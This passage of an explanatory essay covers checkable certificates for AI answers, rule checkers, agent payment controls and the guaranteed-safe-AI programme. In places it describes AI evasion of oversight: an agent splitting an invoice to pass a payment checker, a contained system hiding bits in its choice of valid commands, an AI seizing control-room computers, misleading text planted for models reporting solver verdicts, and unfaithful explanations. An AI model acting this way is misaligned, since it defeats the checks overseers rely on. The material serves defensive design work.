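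*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) accepts a model's specification only if the model proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by people. The best method tested completed the whole task, including the program and its proof, for only one of the 161 problems. Equivalence proofs are demanding, and they don't help if the model and the people misunderstood the request in the same way.

### Is a statement easier to judge than a proof?

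These defences make sense only if people can judge a statement much more easily than a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is the best case, since its definition takes three lines and its proof takes about 17 million. Two older criticisms of program verification suggest that most cases are less favourable.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used it in their own work. Proofs about programs are long and tedious, so nobody would read, retell, simplify or reuse them. They also argued that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal.

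Kernels have largely answered the complaint about reading, because a program can check every step of a 17-million-line proof without anyone reading it. But the check doesn't provide the other benefits of the social process, as the mathematicians struggling with OpenAI's paper have found. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have explained it properly.

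The informal step remains, though it is often much smaller than it used to be, depending on how many new definitions the statement needs. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short in Lean only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function and the complex numbers. Those definitions have been through the kind of social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Many people have built on them, and people tend to discover a wrong definition when they can't prove a fact that should follow from it. Thousands of lines of new definitions that AI agents wrote for a single project, such as those behind Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, have no such history. For such a project, reading the statement still takes less work than reading the proof, but it takes considerable work.

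Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raises a different objection, that a proof can be conclusive about an abstract program, which is a mathematical object, but not about a physical computer. Claims about how a machine will behave rest on observation, however many theorems support them. This matters much more for software than for the Riemann hypothesis, where it matters little because only the checking takes place on a physical machine, and anyone can repeat it on another. The theorem about lean-zip is true, but the compiled program could still crash because Lean's runtime did not behave as the mathematical model assumed.

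Fetzer's argument rules out certainty about running programs, but a proof can still narrow down where a fault could be. If `withdraw` were proved to meet a correct specification, the bank could stop looking for mistakes in the function's arithmetic. It would still have to test whether the number that reaches the function is the one the customer typed.

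## Which AI answers can carry a certificate

The bank could prove things about `withdraw` only after somebody had written down exactly what the function should do. Most requests to AI systems come without such a statement, and some couldn't have one. Four conditions decide whether an answer can carry a certificate, and all of them follow from how checkers work:

- **Formal definition.** A precise rule settles which answers are correct. Without one, soundness promises nothing.
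- **Given inputs.** Correctness depends only on the answer and on inputs that the checker receives. Suppose a model tells a user that a shop is open. The checker reads the same question, answer and certificate whether or not the shop has closed early, so it gives the same verdict in both cases. A sound checker can therefore only reject.
- **Short certificate.** For this answer, some certificate exists that the producer can find and the checker can read in the time available.
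- **Independent checker.** The checker doesn't rely on the producer's judgment. A checker that asks the producer whether a step is valid will accept the producer's own mistakes.

A signed message from the shopkeeper would help with the second condition, but the user would then have to trust the shopkeeper as well.

A solved Sudoku meets all four conditions. The rules define a correct solution, the printed puzzle is the input, and the completed grid serves as its own certificate. The checker compares the grid with the printed digits and checks the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use Sudoku to argue that a symbolic checker should decide whether to accept a neural network's answer when somebody can specify the constraints, checking is easy compared with solving, and a violation would have serious consequences. The first two of these overlap with the conditions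 above, and the third concerns whether a certificate is worth the trouble.

A formal definition isn't enough to make an answer checkable, because the checker also needs the facts the definition refers to. A formal definition of a happy marriage would refer to how two people feel, and no checker receives that as an input. This problem would remain even if formal languages could in principle express most of what people care about, "Love included", as *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues.

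### Eleven kinds of answer

Whether a condition fails depends on what the user wants the answer to be. For example, a schedule may obey every rule without being the best one, so the table lists each answer with the claim made about it.

| Answer, and the claim made for it | First condition to fail | What a checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof of a given statement | None | The statement follows from the axioms |
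| A counterexample to a precise conjecture | Usually none | The example breaks the conjecture |
| A schedule, as the best possible | Short certificate | It breaks none of the listed rules |
| A program, as doing what the user asked | Formal definition | It meets a written specification |
| A chip layout, as one that will work once made | Given inputs | The wiring matches the circuit diagram and obeys the spacing rules |
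| A chess move, as the best in the position | Short certificate | The move is legal, or forces mate within a few moves |
| A database query, as answering a question in English | Formal definition | The rows returned are the ones the query selects |
| A translation, as faithful | Formal definition | Every figure in the original appears in the translation |
| A summary, as fair | Formal definition | Its quotations appear in the original |
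| A factual claim with a citation, as true | Given inputs | The quoted words appear in the cited document |
| A medical diagnosis, as correct | Given inputs | The recorded findings meet a coded list of criteria |

Some counterexamples need more than a quick calculation to check. If a number's Collatz sequence returned to that number without reaching 1, anybody could check the loop, but a claim that the sequence grew forever would need a proof, because no finite stretch of it would show that.

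The length of the chess move's certificate depends on how many moves ahead it must cover. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, a certificate for a forced mate in three needs only 900 lines of play, which a computer can check instantly. The claim that a move is the best one usually has no such limit, so its certificate might have to cover the rest of the game.

In the database example, a query's results can pass the check and still not be what the user wanted. Someone asks for "customers who left last year", and the model writes a query for customers who closed their accounts. A checker can confirm that the query returned exactly those customers, but not whether the user also meant people who had stopped buying.

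The independent checker doesn't fail first in any of the eleven rows. Developers usually give it up later, to get around one of the other failures. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a faithful translation, so a developer asks a second language model whether the translation is faithful. This produces a verdict, but nobody has proved the second model sound, as with the trained verifiers in the section on complexity.

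### What a tax certificate covers

The right-hand column of the table consists mostly of partial certificates. A tax calculation shows how one works and where it stops. Suppose a country has three tax rules, which programmers have coded:

1. Taxable income is income minus an allowance of 10,000 and minus any home-office deduction.
2. If the taxpayer regularly uses a room at home for work, the deduction is the cost of the room, up to 1,000.
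3. The tax is 20% of taxable income.

A taxpayer tells a model that she earned 42,000, spent 800 on a room, and works there two afternoons a week. The model answers that she owes 6,240 and attaches this certificate:

```
facts     income = 42,000;  room cost = 800;  regular use = yes
rule 2    deduction = 800
rule 1    taxable income = 42,000 − 10,000 − 800 = 31,200
rule 3    tax = 20% of 31,200 = 6,240
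```

The checker confirms that each rule exists, that its conditions match the facts, and that the sums are right. It could just as easily do the whole calculation itself. The certificate is useful mainly because it lists the facts that the answer depends on, so the taxpayer can look at them. What the checker has established is a conditional statement: *if these facts are true and these coded rules are the law, the tax is 6,240.*

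If she forgot 3,000 of freelance income, she owes 20% of 34,200, which is 6,840, but the certificate still passes. Her employer could sign a statement of her salary, but no document proves that she had no other income.

The phrase "regular use" is a different problem, because the law's wording doesn't settle whether two afternoons a week is regular, and the model simply wrote "yes". If the tax office decides it isn't, the taxpayer loses the deduction and owes 20% of 32,000, or 6,400. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model translating an ambiguous requirement into logic may choose one reading without saying so, and describes a tool that screens each requirement for this before translating it. A more useful answer would give both amounts, each with its certificate, and tell her that the difference of 160 depends on what counts as regular.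 She could then ask the tax office whether two afternoons a week is enough.

The data used to test such translations can also be ambiguous. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a tool for translating English requirements into a logic of events over time, reports removing 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. For driving law, the main obstacle was a gap between the law's vocabulary and the basic terms available in the logic.

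*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested the approach on 100 invented taxpayers and nine sections of the US tax code. The sections had already been edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, so problems like "regular use" shouldn't arise. In one set-up, the model had to translate both the law and the taxpayer's situation into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog engine worked out the tax. An answer counted as right only if it matched the true amount to the nearest dollar.

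OpenAI's o3 got 56 cases right and 44 wrong by calculating directly. With Prolog it got 75 right and 15 wrong, and in the other 10 its program failed to give an answer. The wrong answers most likely came from the translation into Prolog, because the engine follows whatever rules and facts it receives. GPT-5 gained less, since Prolog cut its wrong answers from 24 to 13 but also cut its right answers from 76 to 53. The researchers report much better results when the model received a correct hand-written translation of the law and had to supply only the facts.

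### Commercial rule checkers

Companies already sell this kind of check. Amazon Web Services' *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (August 2025) announced the general release of Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, such as a bank's rules for approving mortgages. Language models turn it into logical rules, which experts at the bank can inspect, test and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, language models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and premises, contradicts them, or is consistent with them but doesn't follow.

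*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) illustrates this with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value and come in packs of five, but using credits reduces their discount to 25%. Everyone pays 10% tax on what they spend. A visitor over 65 with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can get in during the low season, and it says no.

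Without credits, she pays $37.50 less 40%, plus $10, which is $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, 35 cents too much. With credits, the price is $37.50 less 25%, plus $10, or $38.125. She buys $15 of credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so she can get in. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the rules. The researchers asked two Claude models to judge the answer, and both accepted it.

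The solver's reasoning is exact, but the translations can be wrong. To reduce this risk, the service has several models translate each answer and can require all the translations to agree. The researchers tested it on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 1,689 answers of which 1,131 were valid, and compared it with language models acting as judges:

| Method | Valid answers approved | Invalid answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
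|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Rule checker, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 8.0% |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for the first row. They define this as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, here 10 out of 1,689. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The checker in the first row isn't sound in the stricter sense used in earlier sections, because it approved wrong answers.

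For someone who acts only on approved answers, the last column matters more. On this dataset, the formal check's approvals were modestly more reliable than those of the judge with extended thinking (about one in 18 was wrong, compared with one in 14), but the judge approved almost four times as many valid answers. The formal check also has the advantage of returning the rules it used, or a scenario like the one with the credits, which the customer can inspect.

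The verdict also covers only what the policy's variables describe. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The checker may mark this valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The service also blocks nothing itself, but reports its findings for the customer's software to act on. AWS added new tools for refining policies in June 2026, and its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) repeated that the results are only as good as the policy.

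A user can get a wrong answer even when the verdict is correct, because a language model usually writes the final reply. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, planted misleading text where five open models would read it while reporting a solver's verdict. Some replies quoted the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Stronger warnings in the model's instructions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The reliable remedy was to have an ordinary program derive the conclusion from the verdict and print it, without letting the model rephrase it.

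### Proof-carrying certificates for language-model text

A coded policy exists only where somebody has written one. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes certificates for a wider range of text, including answers that a model bases on documents it has looked up. These certificates cover the calculations that surrounding software makes from the model's output, but not whether the answer is true.

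In Koomullil's medical example, a system recommends a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys. A language model splits the recommendation into twelve claims and compares each with the documents, which support eleven of them. The twelfth is that the patient's kidney function, measured at 22, is within the drug's permitted range, but the drug's label sets a minimum of 25 for the standard dose. With Koomullil's invented weights, the documents support 92% of the answer and contradict 8%. The limit for contradictions is 5%, so the software withholds the full answer and returns only the eleven supported claims.

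Lean checks that the software added up the weights correctly and applied the limit. But a language model decided that the label contradicts the claim, and if it had missed the contradiction, the certificate would still have been valid. Koomullil lists five assumptions that no proof can establish, including that the model labels support and contradiction correctly and that the separate claims together match the original answer. Each certificate lists the assumptions it uses, so an auditor can ask what evidence supports them.

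He tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several articles. He altered one claim in each of 300 answers and kept the 264 that a panel of three models judged to contradict the sources. GPT-5 then compared the answers with the documents. The method blocked all 264 altered answers and wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered ones. At the threshold he had registered in advance, it wrongly blocked 22.7% of them.

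The 100% overstates how well the method works, because GPT-5 was also on the panel. Alterations it had failed to recognise as contradictions were less likely to get into the test. Koomullil had also rewritten three of his six hypotheses after earlier runs. GPT-5's contradiction scores by themselves blocked 97.7% of the altered answers and 4.4% of the unaltered ones. The complete method caught six more altered answers than the scores alone, and wrongly blocked four more unaltered ones. So the test is mainly evidence of how well GPT-5 spots contradictions.

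The cryptographic proofs of inference described in the section on complexity certify only which model produced a text. With *Sable* (2026), one such system, a verifier can check a proof in 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core, although the proofs are 106 to 477 MiB. Such a proof can mean little for the user. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that, in early experiments, converting a model to whole-number arithmetic squeezed its internal values so much that the model produced nonsense. A proof that the converted model had produced that text would still have been valid.

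### Checks that resemble certificates

When an answer can't carry a certificate, people rely on other signs that it is right. These can be good evidence, but none of them proves that the particular answer is correct.

Review by another model can filter out many mistakes. In the test of Amazon's rule checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 523 of the 558 invalid answers. That rate holds for answers like those in the test, but it could be much lower for answers from a system that has learned what the reviewer approves. Earlier studies that Huang and Deng cite found that adding certain phrases to a text can reverse a model judge's decision.

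A reviewer's objection can be stronger evidence than an approval. If a reviewer rejects 7 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 because 21 divides both, the user can do the two divisions and needn't trust the reviewer. An approval gives the user nothing similar to check.

**Agreement among samples.** Jurayj and colleagues also accepted a model's answer only if two separate attempts gave the same amount. For GPT-5 calculating directly, this changed the results from 76 right and 24 wrong to 73 right, 9 wrong and 18 declined, so the error rate among the answers given fell from 24% to 11%. But in the 9 wrong cases, both attempts gave the same wrong amount to the dollar, which would be very unlikely if the errors were random. Under the same rule, the weaker DeepSeek-V3 gave 16 right and 15 wrong answers, so its agreement was little evidence of correctness.

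Combining two methods doesn't reliably help either. When one attempt calculated directly and the other used Prolog, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 8% for DeepSeek-R1 but stayed at about 11% for GPT-5.

**Stated confidence.** A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. About ten of every 1,000 such answers will still be wrong, and the user can't tell which. Calibration measured on one kind of question may fail on another. Kong and colleagues cite SATNet, a neural network that solved 98.3% of Sudokus like those it had trained on, with 31 to 42 printed digits, but 3.2% of those with 17 to 34. Confidence is still useful for deciding which answers to inspect first, if someone has measured its calibration on similar questions.

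A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, though people naturally read it that way. Huang and Deng summarise a study that gave reasoning models hints that influenced their answers. For some types of hint, the models acknowledged the influence only 25% of the time.

If an explanation is an argument that the user can check, it matters less whether the model made it up afterwards, because that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. But most explanations mix steps anyone can verify with steps that only sound right. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin) has a language model translate the reasoning into logic and uses the z3 solver to test whether it holds, but a wrong step can pass if the translation is bad.

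An explanation is more dependable if a program derives it from the thing it describes. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied access policies, the rules that decide who may use which files and services in a company's cloud account. They found that language models explained these policies fluently but couldn't reason about them precisely. Their tool computes exactly which requests a policy allows, has a model simplify the description, and uses the computed version if the simplified one is too inaccurate. People reviewing policy changes with the tool got the hardest part of the task right 93% of the time, up from 39%.

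## Agent actions, advice and claims about the world

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it, so a user can check it first and discard it if it fails. An AI agent, which uses other software to send messages, change files or spend money, may do damage before anybody checks its actions. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is always 21, but whether an action was right depends on the state of the world when the agent acted, how other people responded and what happened later. Of the four conditions in the previous section, actions usually fail the one about given inputs, because nobody recorded some of the facts a checker would need and others don't exist yet.

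### Paying an invoice

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills, and an invoice for £4,200 arrives by email from a printing firm. Under company policy the agent may pay without asking anybody if:

- the amount is at most £5,000;
- the bank account is on the list of approved suppliers;
- the company hasn't already paid this invoice;
- the agent's payments this month, including this one, come to at most £20,000.

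The agent submits a payment order with a certificate that gives the firm's entry in the list and the month's earlier payments, which total £12,750. The checker compares these with the company's records, confirms that 12,750 + 4,200 = 16,950 is under the limit, and releases the money. The certificate saves little work here, because the checker could have looked everything up itself. It matters more that only the checker can log in to the bank, because an agent with the password could skip the check. The checker must also test the order the bank will receive, not the agent's description of it.

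A correct check can pass two actions that together break the rule, if they are submitted at the same time. Suppose two copies of the agent each submit an invoice for £4,200 at the same moment. Both certificates show a total of £16,950 and both pass, but the company has now paid out £21,150. The fix is to make the check and the payment a single step that locks the ledger until it finishes. Databases do this routinely, but the company can only lock records it controls.

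No certificate built from these records can show that the invoice is genuine. A criminal who has broken into the printing firm's mailbox could bill the company for brochures that nobody ordered. If the invoice gives the criminal's account number, the second rule stops the payment, unless he has also tricked somebody into updating the list. Accountants guard against false invoices by comparing them with the purchase order and the delivery note, and a checker can do the same. The check then depends on the delivery note being accurate, and the warehouse worker who signed for forty boxes may not have opened them.

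A certificate also cannot show that paying was wise. The company may need the cash for wages on Friday, or the printing firm may go bankrupt before it delivers the rest of the order. Two directors who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the brochures were worth £4,200.

It is safe to rerun an unreliable program until a sound checker accepts its answer. But the payment rules cover only part of what makes a payment right, so an agent that keeps trying after a rejection may find a wrong payment that the rules allow. If the checker rejects payment of a £7,000 invoice, the agent could split it into two payments of £3,500 and get a valid certificate for each. The company can add a rule about split payments, but it should also stop the agent after a few rejections and have a person review the attempts.

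Sometimes the company can make an action reversible. If the agent only schedules payments and the bank sends them the next morning, someone can cancel them before then. A day's delay is harmless when paying a printing bill, but not when shutting off a leaking gas pipe.

### A proof for each action

Koomullil, whose certificates for text the previous section described, also designed certificates for actions. The language model can only propose actions, in a fixed format. A small program decides whether to carry them out, and Lean's kernel checks the program's certificates.

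The method follows Tony Hoare's way of reasoning about programs. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Suppose an agent has to archive a folder and then delete the original. Deleting requires that an identical copy exists, and the postcondition of archiving guarantees this. If the agent tries to delete first, it can't prove the precondition, and the program blocks the deletion. Koomullil chains such steps into a certificate for the whole sequence. However, the postconditions describe what the file system is supposed to do, so if the disk fails while writing the copy, the files could still be lost.

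Koomullil tested the method by injecting unsafe actions into a controlled file system. The Lean-checked version blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but fell far short of the 95% target he had set in advance. It blocked none of the legitimate actions that destroy data.

The third of the unsafe actions that got through met the written conditions, which left out whatever made the actions dangerous, so Lean's proofs were not at fault. If a rule forbids deleting protected files, an agent might still overwrite one with an empty file. Koomullil points out that the log of missed attacks shows which conditions to extend. That helps with the attacks in the test, but not with attacks nobody has tried. He also departed from his registered design by injecting the unsafe actions directly, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would fare against an agent that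 looks for gaps.

For rules as simple as those for the invoice, a company may not need a proof for every action. It can prove once that the program applying the rules is correct, which is roughly what Amazon's engineers have done for Cedar. Proofs for individual actions are more useful when the action is itself a program, such as an agent's script for tidying up thousands of files. Running the script would show what it does, but only after it had changed the files. A proof can show beforehand that the script changes nothing outside one folder, much as proof-carrying code shows that a packet filter stays within its memory. Koomullil recommends his certificates only where a mistake costs about ten times as much as checking.

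### Advice

When a model gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it. Suppose a woman with £20,000 in savings asks a model whether to invest the money or pay off part of her mortgage. Her mortgage rate is 5% a year, and the lender charges a £200 fee for early repayment. The model advises her to repay.

Part of this advice can come with a certificate. Repaying saves her £1,000 in interest over the next year and incurs a £200 fee, a gain of £800. Investing the £20,000 instead would have to return more than 800/20,000 = 4% to beat that. A checker can compare the interest rate and the fee with her mortgage contract and redo the sums. This establishes that, leaving tax aside, repaying makes her better off after a year if investments return less than 4%.

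Nobody can certify that they will return less than 4%. Even if somebody could, she might want to keep the money available in case she loses her job, or lend it to her brother. The model can ask about such aims and list them as assumptions, as the tax certificate in the previous section listed its facts, so she can see which ones would change the recommendation. But thoughtful people disagree about how much her brother's needs should count against her own security, and that isn't a fact anybody can look up.

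Advice can also change the facts it depends on. If a popular chatbot tells its users that a bank is about to fail, enough of them may withdraw their money to make it fail. The prediction would then be correct, but few people would call it good advice. Advice may even change the aims by which people judge it. If a model persuades someone to train as a surgeon, she may care in ten years about things that mean nothing to her now, and it isn't obvious whether the advice should have served her current aims or her later ones.

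*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to write down formally, even though it looks simpler than a test for good advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts, so a checker would need a very detailed model of the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

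### Guaranteed safe AI

The main proposal in that paper is for AI systems whose effects people can model. The paper's seventeen authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call it guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
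- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*.

Suppose a water company lets an AI system control a pump. The tank holds 100 units and must never overflow or fall below 10. Each minute the system chooses an inflow u between 0 and 10. Engineers have studied the records and put into the world model that customers use between 2 and 6 units a minute, with no guess about where in that range. If the level is now x, the next level will be between x + u − 6 and x + u − 2. It is therefore sure to stay between 10 and 100 exactly when

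16 ≤ x + u ≤ 102.

A gatekeeper, a checker placed between the AI system and the pump, tests every command against this condition. At level 97 it rejects an inflow of 8, because 97 + 8 = 105 and the tank would overflow if customers used only 2 units.

The tank must also never reach a level at which every command is illegal. An inflow of 6 is legal at any level from 10 to 96, and an inflow of 0 is legal above that. So if the tank starts within its limits, a legal command always exists, and every legal command keeps the tank within its limits for another minute. By induction, it stays there as long as the model is right. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chooses its commands, so the company doesn't have to understand or trust the system.

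Where no strict proof is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that becomes reliable with enough computation. They rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics are at level 4. One system can combine models from different levels, such as a higher-level model of its sensors and a lower-level model of the people around it. For people, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each, as the tank's proof does for every rate of use between 2 and 6.

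### How the model enters a safety argument

Suppose a water main bursts, and customers and the leak together take 15 units a minute. At level 12, an inflow of 4 is legal because 12 + 4 = 16, but the level falls to 1. The proof is still correct, because it is about a tank that loses at most 6 units a minute. Anyone who uses it to argue that the real tank is safe must also give evidence, from records, measurements and inspections, that the model covers whatever will happen.

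The two claims combine in a simple way. Let δ be the verifier's bound on the probability that harm occurs while the model holds, and let m be the probability that the model fails at some point. Harm can occur only in one of these two ways, so

P(harm) ≤ δ + m.

If the engineers estimate m at 1 in 100, reducing δ from one in a million to one in a billion makes almost no difference, so they would do better to study the pipes.

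The risk that the model fails also builds up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but about 37% for 1,000.

The verifier can't prove a value for ε, because ε describes the match between the model and the world. Estimating ε from ordinary operation is also risky, since an AI system may behave in ways that the records don't include. For example, the model may allow the system to switch the inflow between 0 and 10 every minute, but in a real pipe, sudden changes of flow cause pressure surges that could burst the main. The system would then have caused the event that the model left out, perhaps without intending to.

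### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anybody can model the things that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online post by Nora Ammann, one of the paper's seventeen authors, quotes and answers many of them. One of them, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs will only ever cover "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars with formally verified software. The guarantee covered errors in the program's design, but not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson adds that a prediction needs detailed data about the starting state as well as a good model. For most of the dangers people worry about, the starting state would include human bodies and minds.

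Biology is the hardest case. Advocates have proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make anything dangerous. Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Some of the disagreement is about what the proposal promises. Dickson interprets its advocates as claiming a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out in reply that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, and that the approach requires only that the failure rate be quantifiable.

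Ammann's main reply is that a model has to be accurate but needn't be exact, so it can use conservative bounds. The range of 2 to 6 units is accurate if customers always stay within it, even though it predicts very little. She argues that researchers could likewise guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body. They could compare each protein that the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies.

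The test would be far easier than simulating a patient, but the model of how proteins bind would still have to detect every dangerous pair. The test also covers only viral infection, so it would miss a gene that makes bacteria produce a toxin.

Bounds can also be too cautious to be useful. If the engineers widened the model to include burst mains, with up to 15 units leaving each minute, a pump that delivers 10 couldn't keep the tank above its minimum, so the verifier couldn't prove that it would. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible. That goes too far for tanks and electrical circuits, but it seems fair for human behaviour, because any set of possible reactions to an email that is sure to include the actual one will also include some terrible ones.

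**Monitors and backups.** Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simple backup system when they disagree. The monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor detects when the model fails. This answers the same commenter's objection that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. A monitor at the water company would detect the burst main within a minute. The backup could then run the pump at full speed, so a tank at 50 would lose 5 units a minute and the staff would have eight minutes to close a valve. If the tank were at 12, the warning would come too late.

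Ammann thinks the approach works best where the science is solid and small differences don't grow unpredictably, as in electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify what is safe. But she hopes it can contain systems able to model and exploit human psychology. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. She answered that people would contain a powerful system by having it solve only well-defined problems and looking only at solutions that the gatekeeper had passed.

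Even then, a system that can choose among several correct solutions could hide a message in its choice. Eleven whole-number inflows are legal at level 50, so each command could carry more than three bits of information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, or at least limiting how much information the choice can carry. If there is only one correct solution, the system can either give it or decline, and that choice carries one bit.

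**Hardware that enforces the rules.** A proof about a machine is of little use if the actual machine differs from the one in the proof. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine's circuits match the proof and contain no hidden backdoor. Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic authentication built into chips. The pump's motor could contain a chip that accepts only commands signed by the gatekeeper, so an AI system that took over the control room's computers still couldn't overfill the tank. She agrees that somebody must then make sure nobody has tampered with the chip. The level sensor needs the same protection, because false readings would lead the gatekeeper to approve harmful commands.

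Hardware works well with a narrow rule. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse to make any sequence that a biosafety board hasn't approved. The proof would then cover only the machine's check of each order against the list of approved sequences, and wouldn't require a model of the human body. The board could still make mistakes, and researchers would have to wait for it to approve new sequences, but the company's list of approved suppliers has the same drawbacks.

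Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that any AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This isn't convincing, because the system only has to predict the results of one plan to do harm, while a guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose. Its predictions could also be encoded in billions of weights that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

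They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that conditions stay the same. If a driverless car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under those conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

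### The programmes in 2026

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt described here to put the proposal into practice. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the programme in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper from scientific world models and proofs, with safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. It intended to show that such systems worked in real applications, and so help persuade governments and companies to put gatekeepers in front of powerful AI.

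The plan changed in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so fast that building better tools for them made more sense than training specialised ones. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that £18 million meant for training models went to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write formal models, specifications and proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it.

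ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a total budget of £59 million, according to its web page. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, though existing projects will finish. A team from one of these projects has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but says events have proved this wrong. Its latest call for proposals, which closed on 1 July 2026, was for security-critical software and hardware, and for teams to attack them.

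ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the world. Even so, the programme has moved towards the area where Dickson's objections are weakest. A program's behaviour follows from its code and a description of the processor, and verified software already has a record of resisting attack. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

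The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* has made a similar move. Until late 2025 it was called *Progress in GSAI*, short for guaranteed safe AI. Its author still likes the 2024 paper, but he found the old framing "very scifi" and thought the word "guarantee" didn't suggest several imperfect layers of defence. He now concentrates on computer security, where he still sees a "world-spec gap". For example, a program can meet its specification exactly while an attacker learns its secrets by measuring how long it takes to run, because the specification doesn't cover running time.

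*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that world models "remain challenging to construct". ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027. One open question in Ammann's thesis is whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, because the plan relies on AI agents for much of the modelling and proving.
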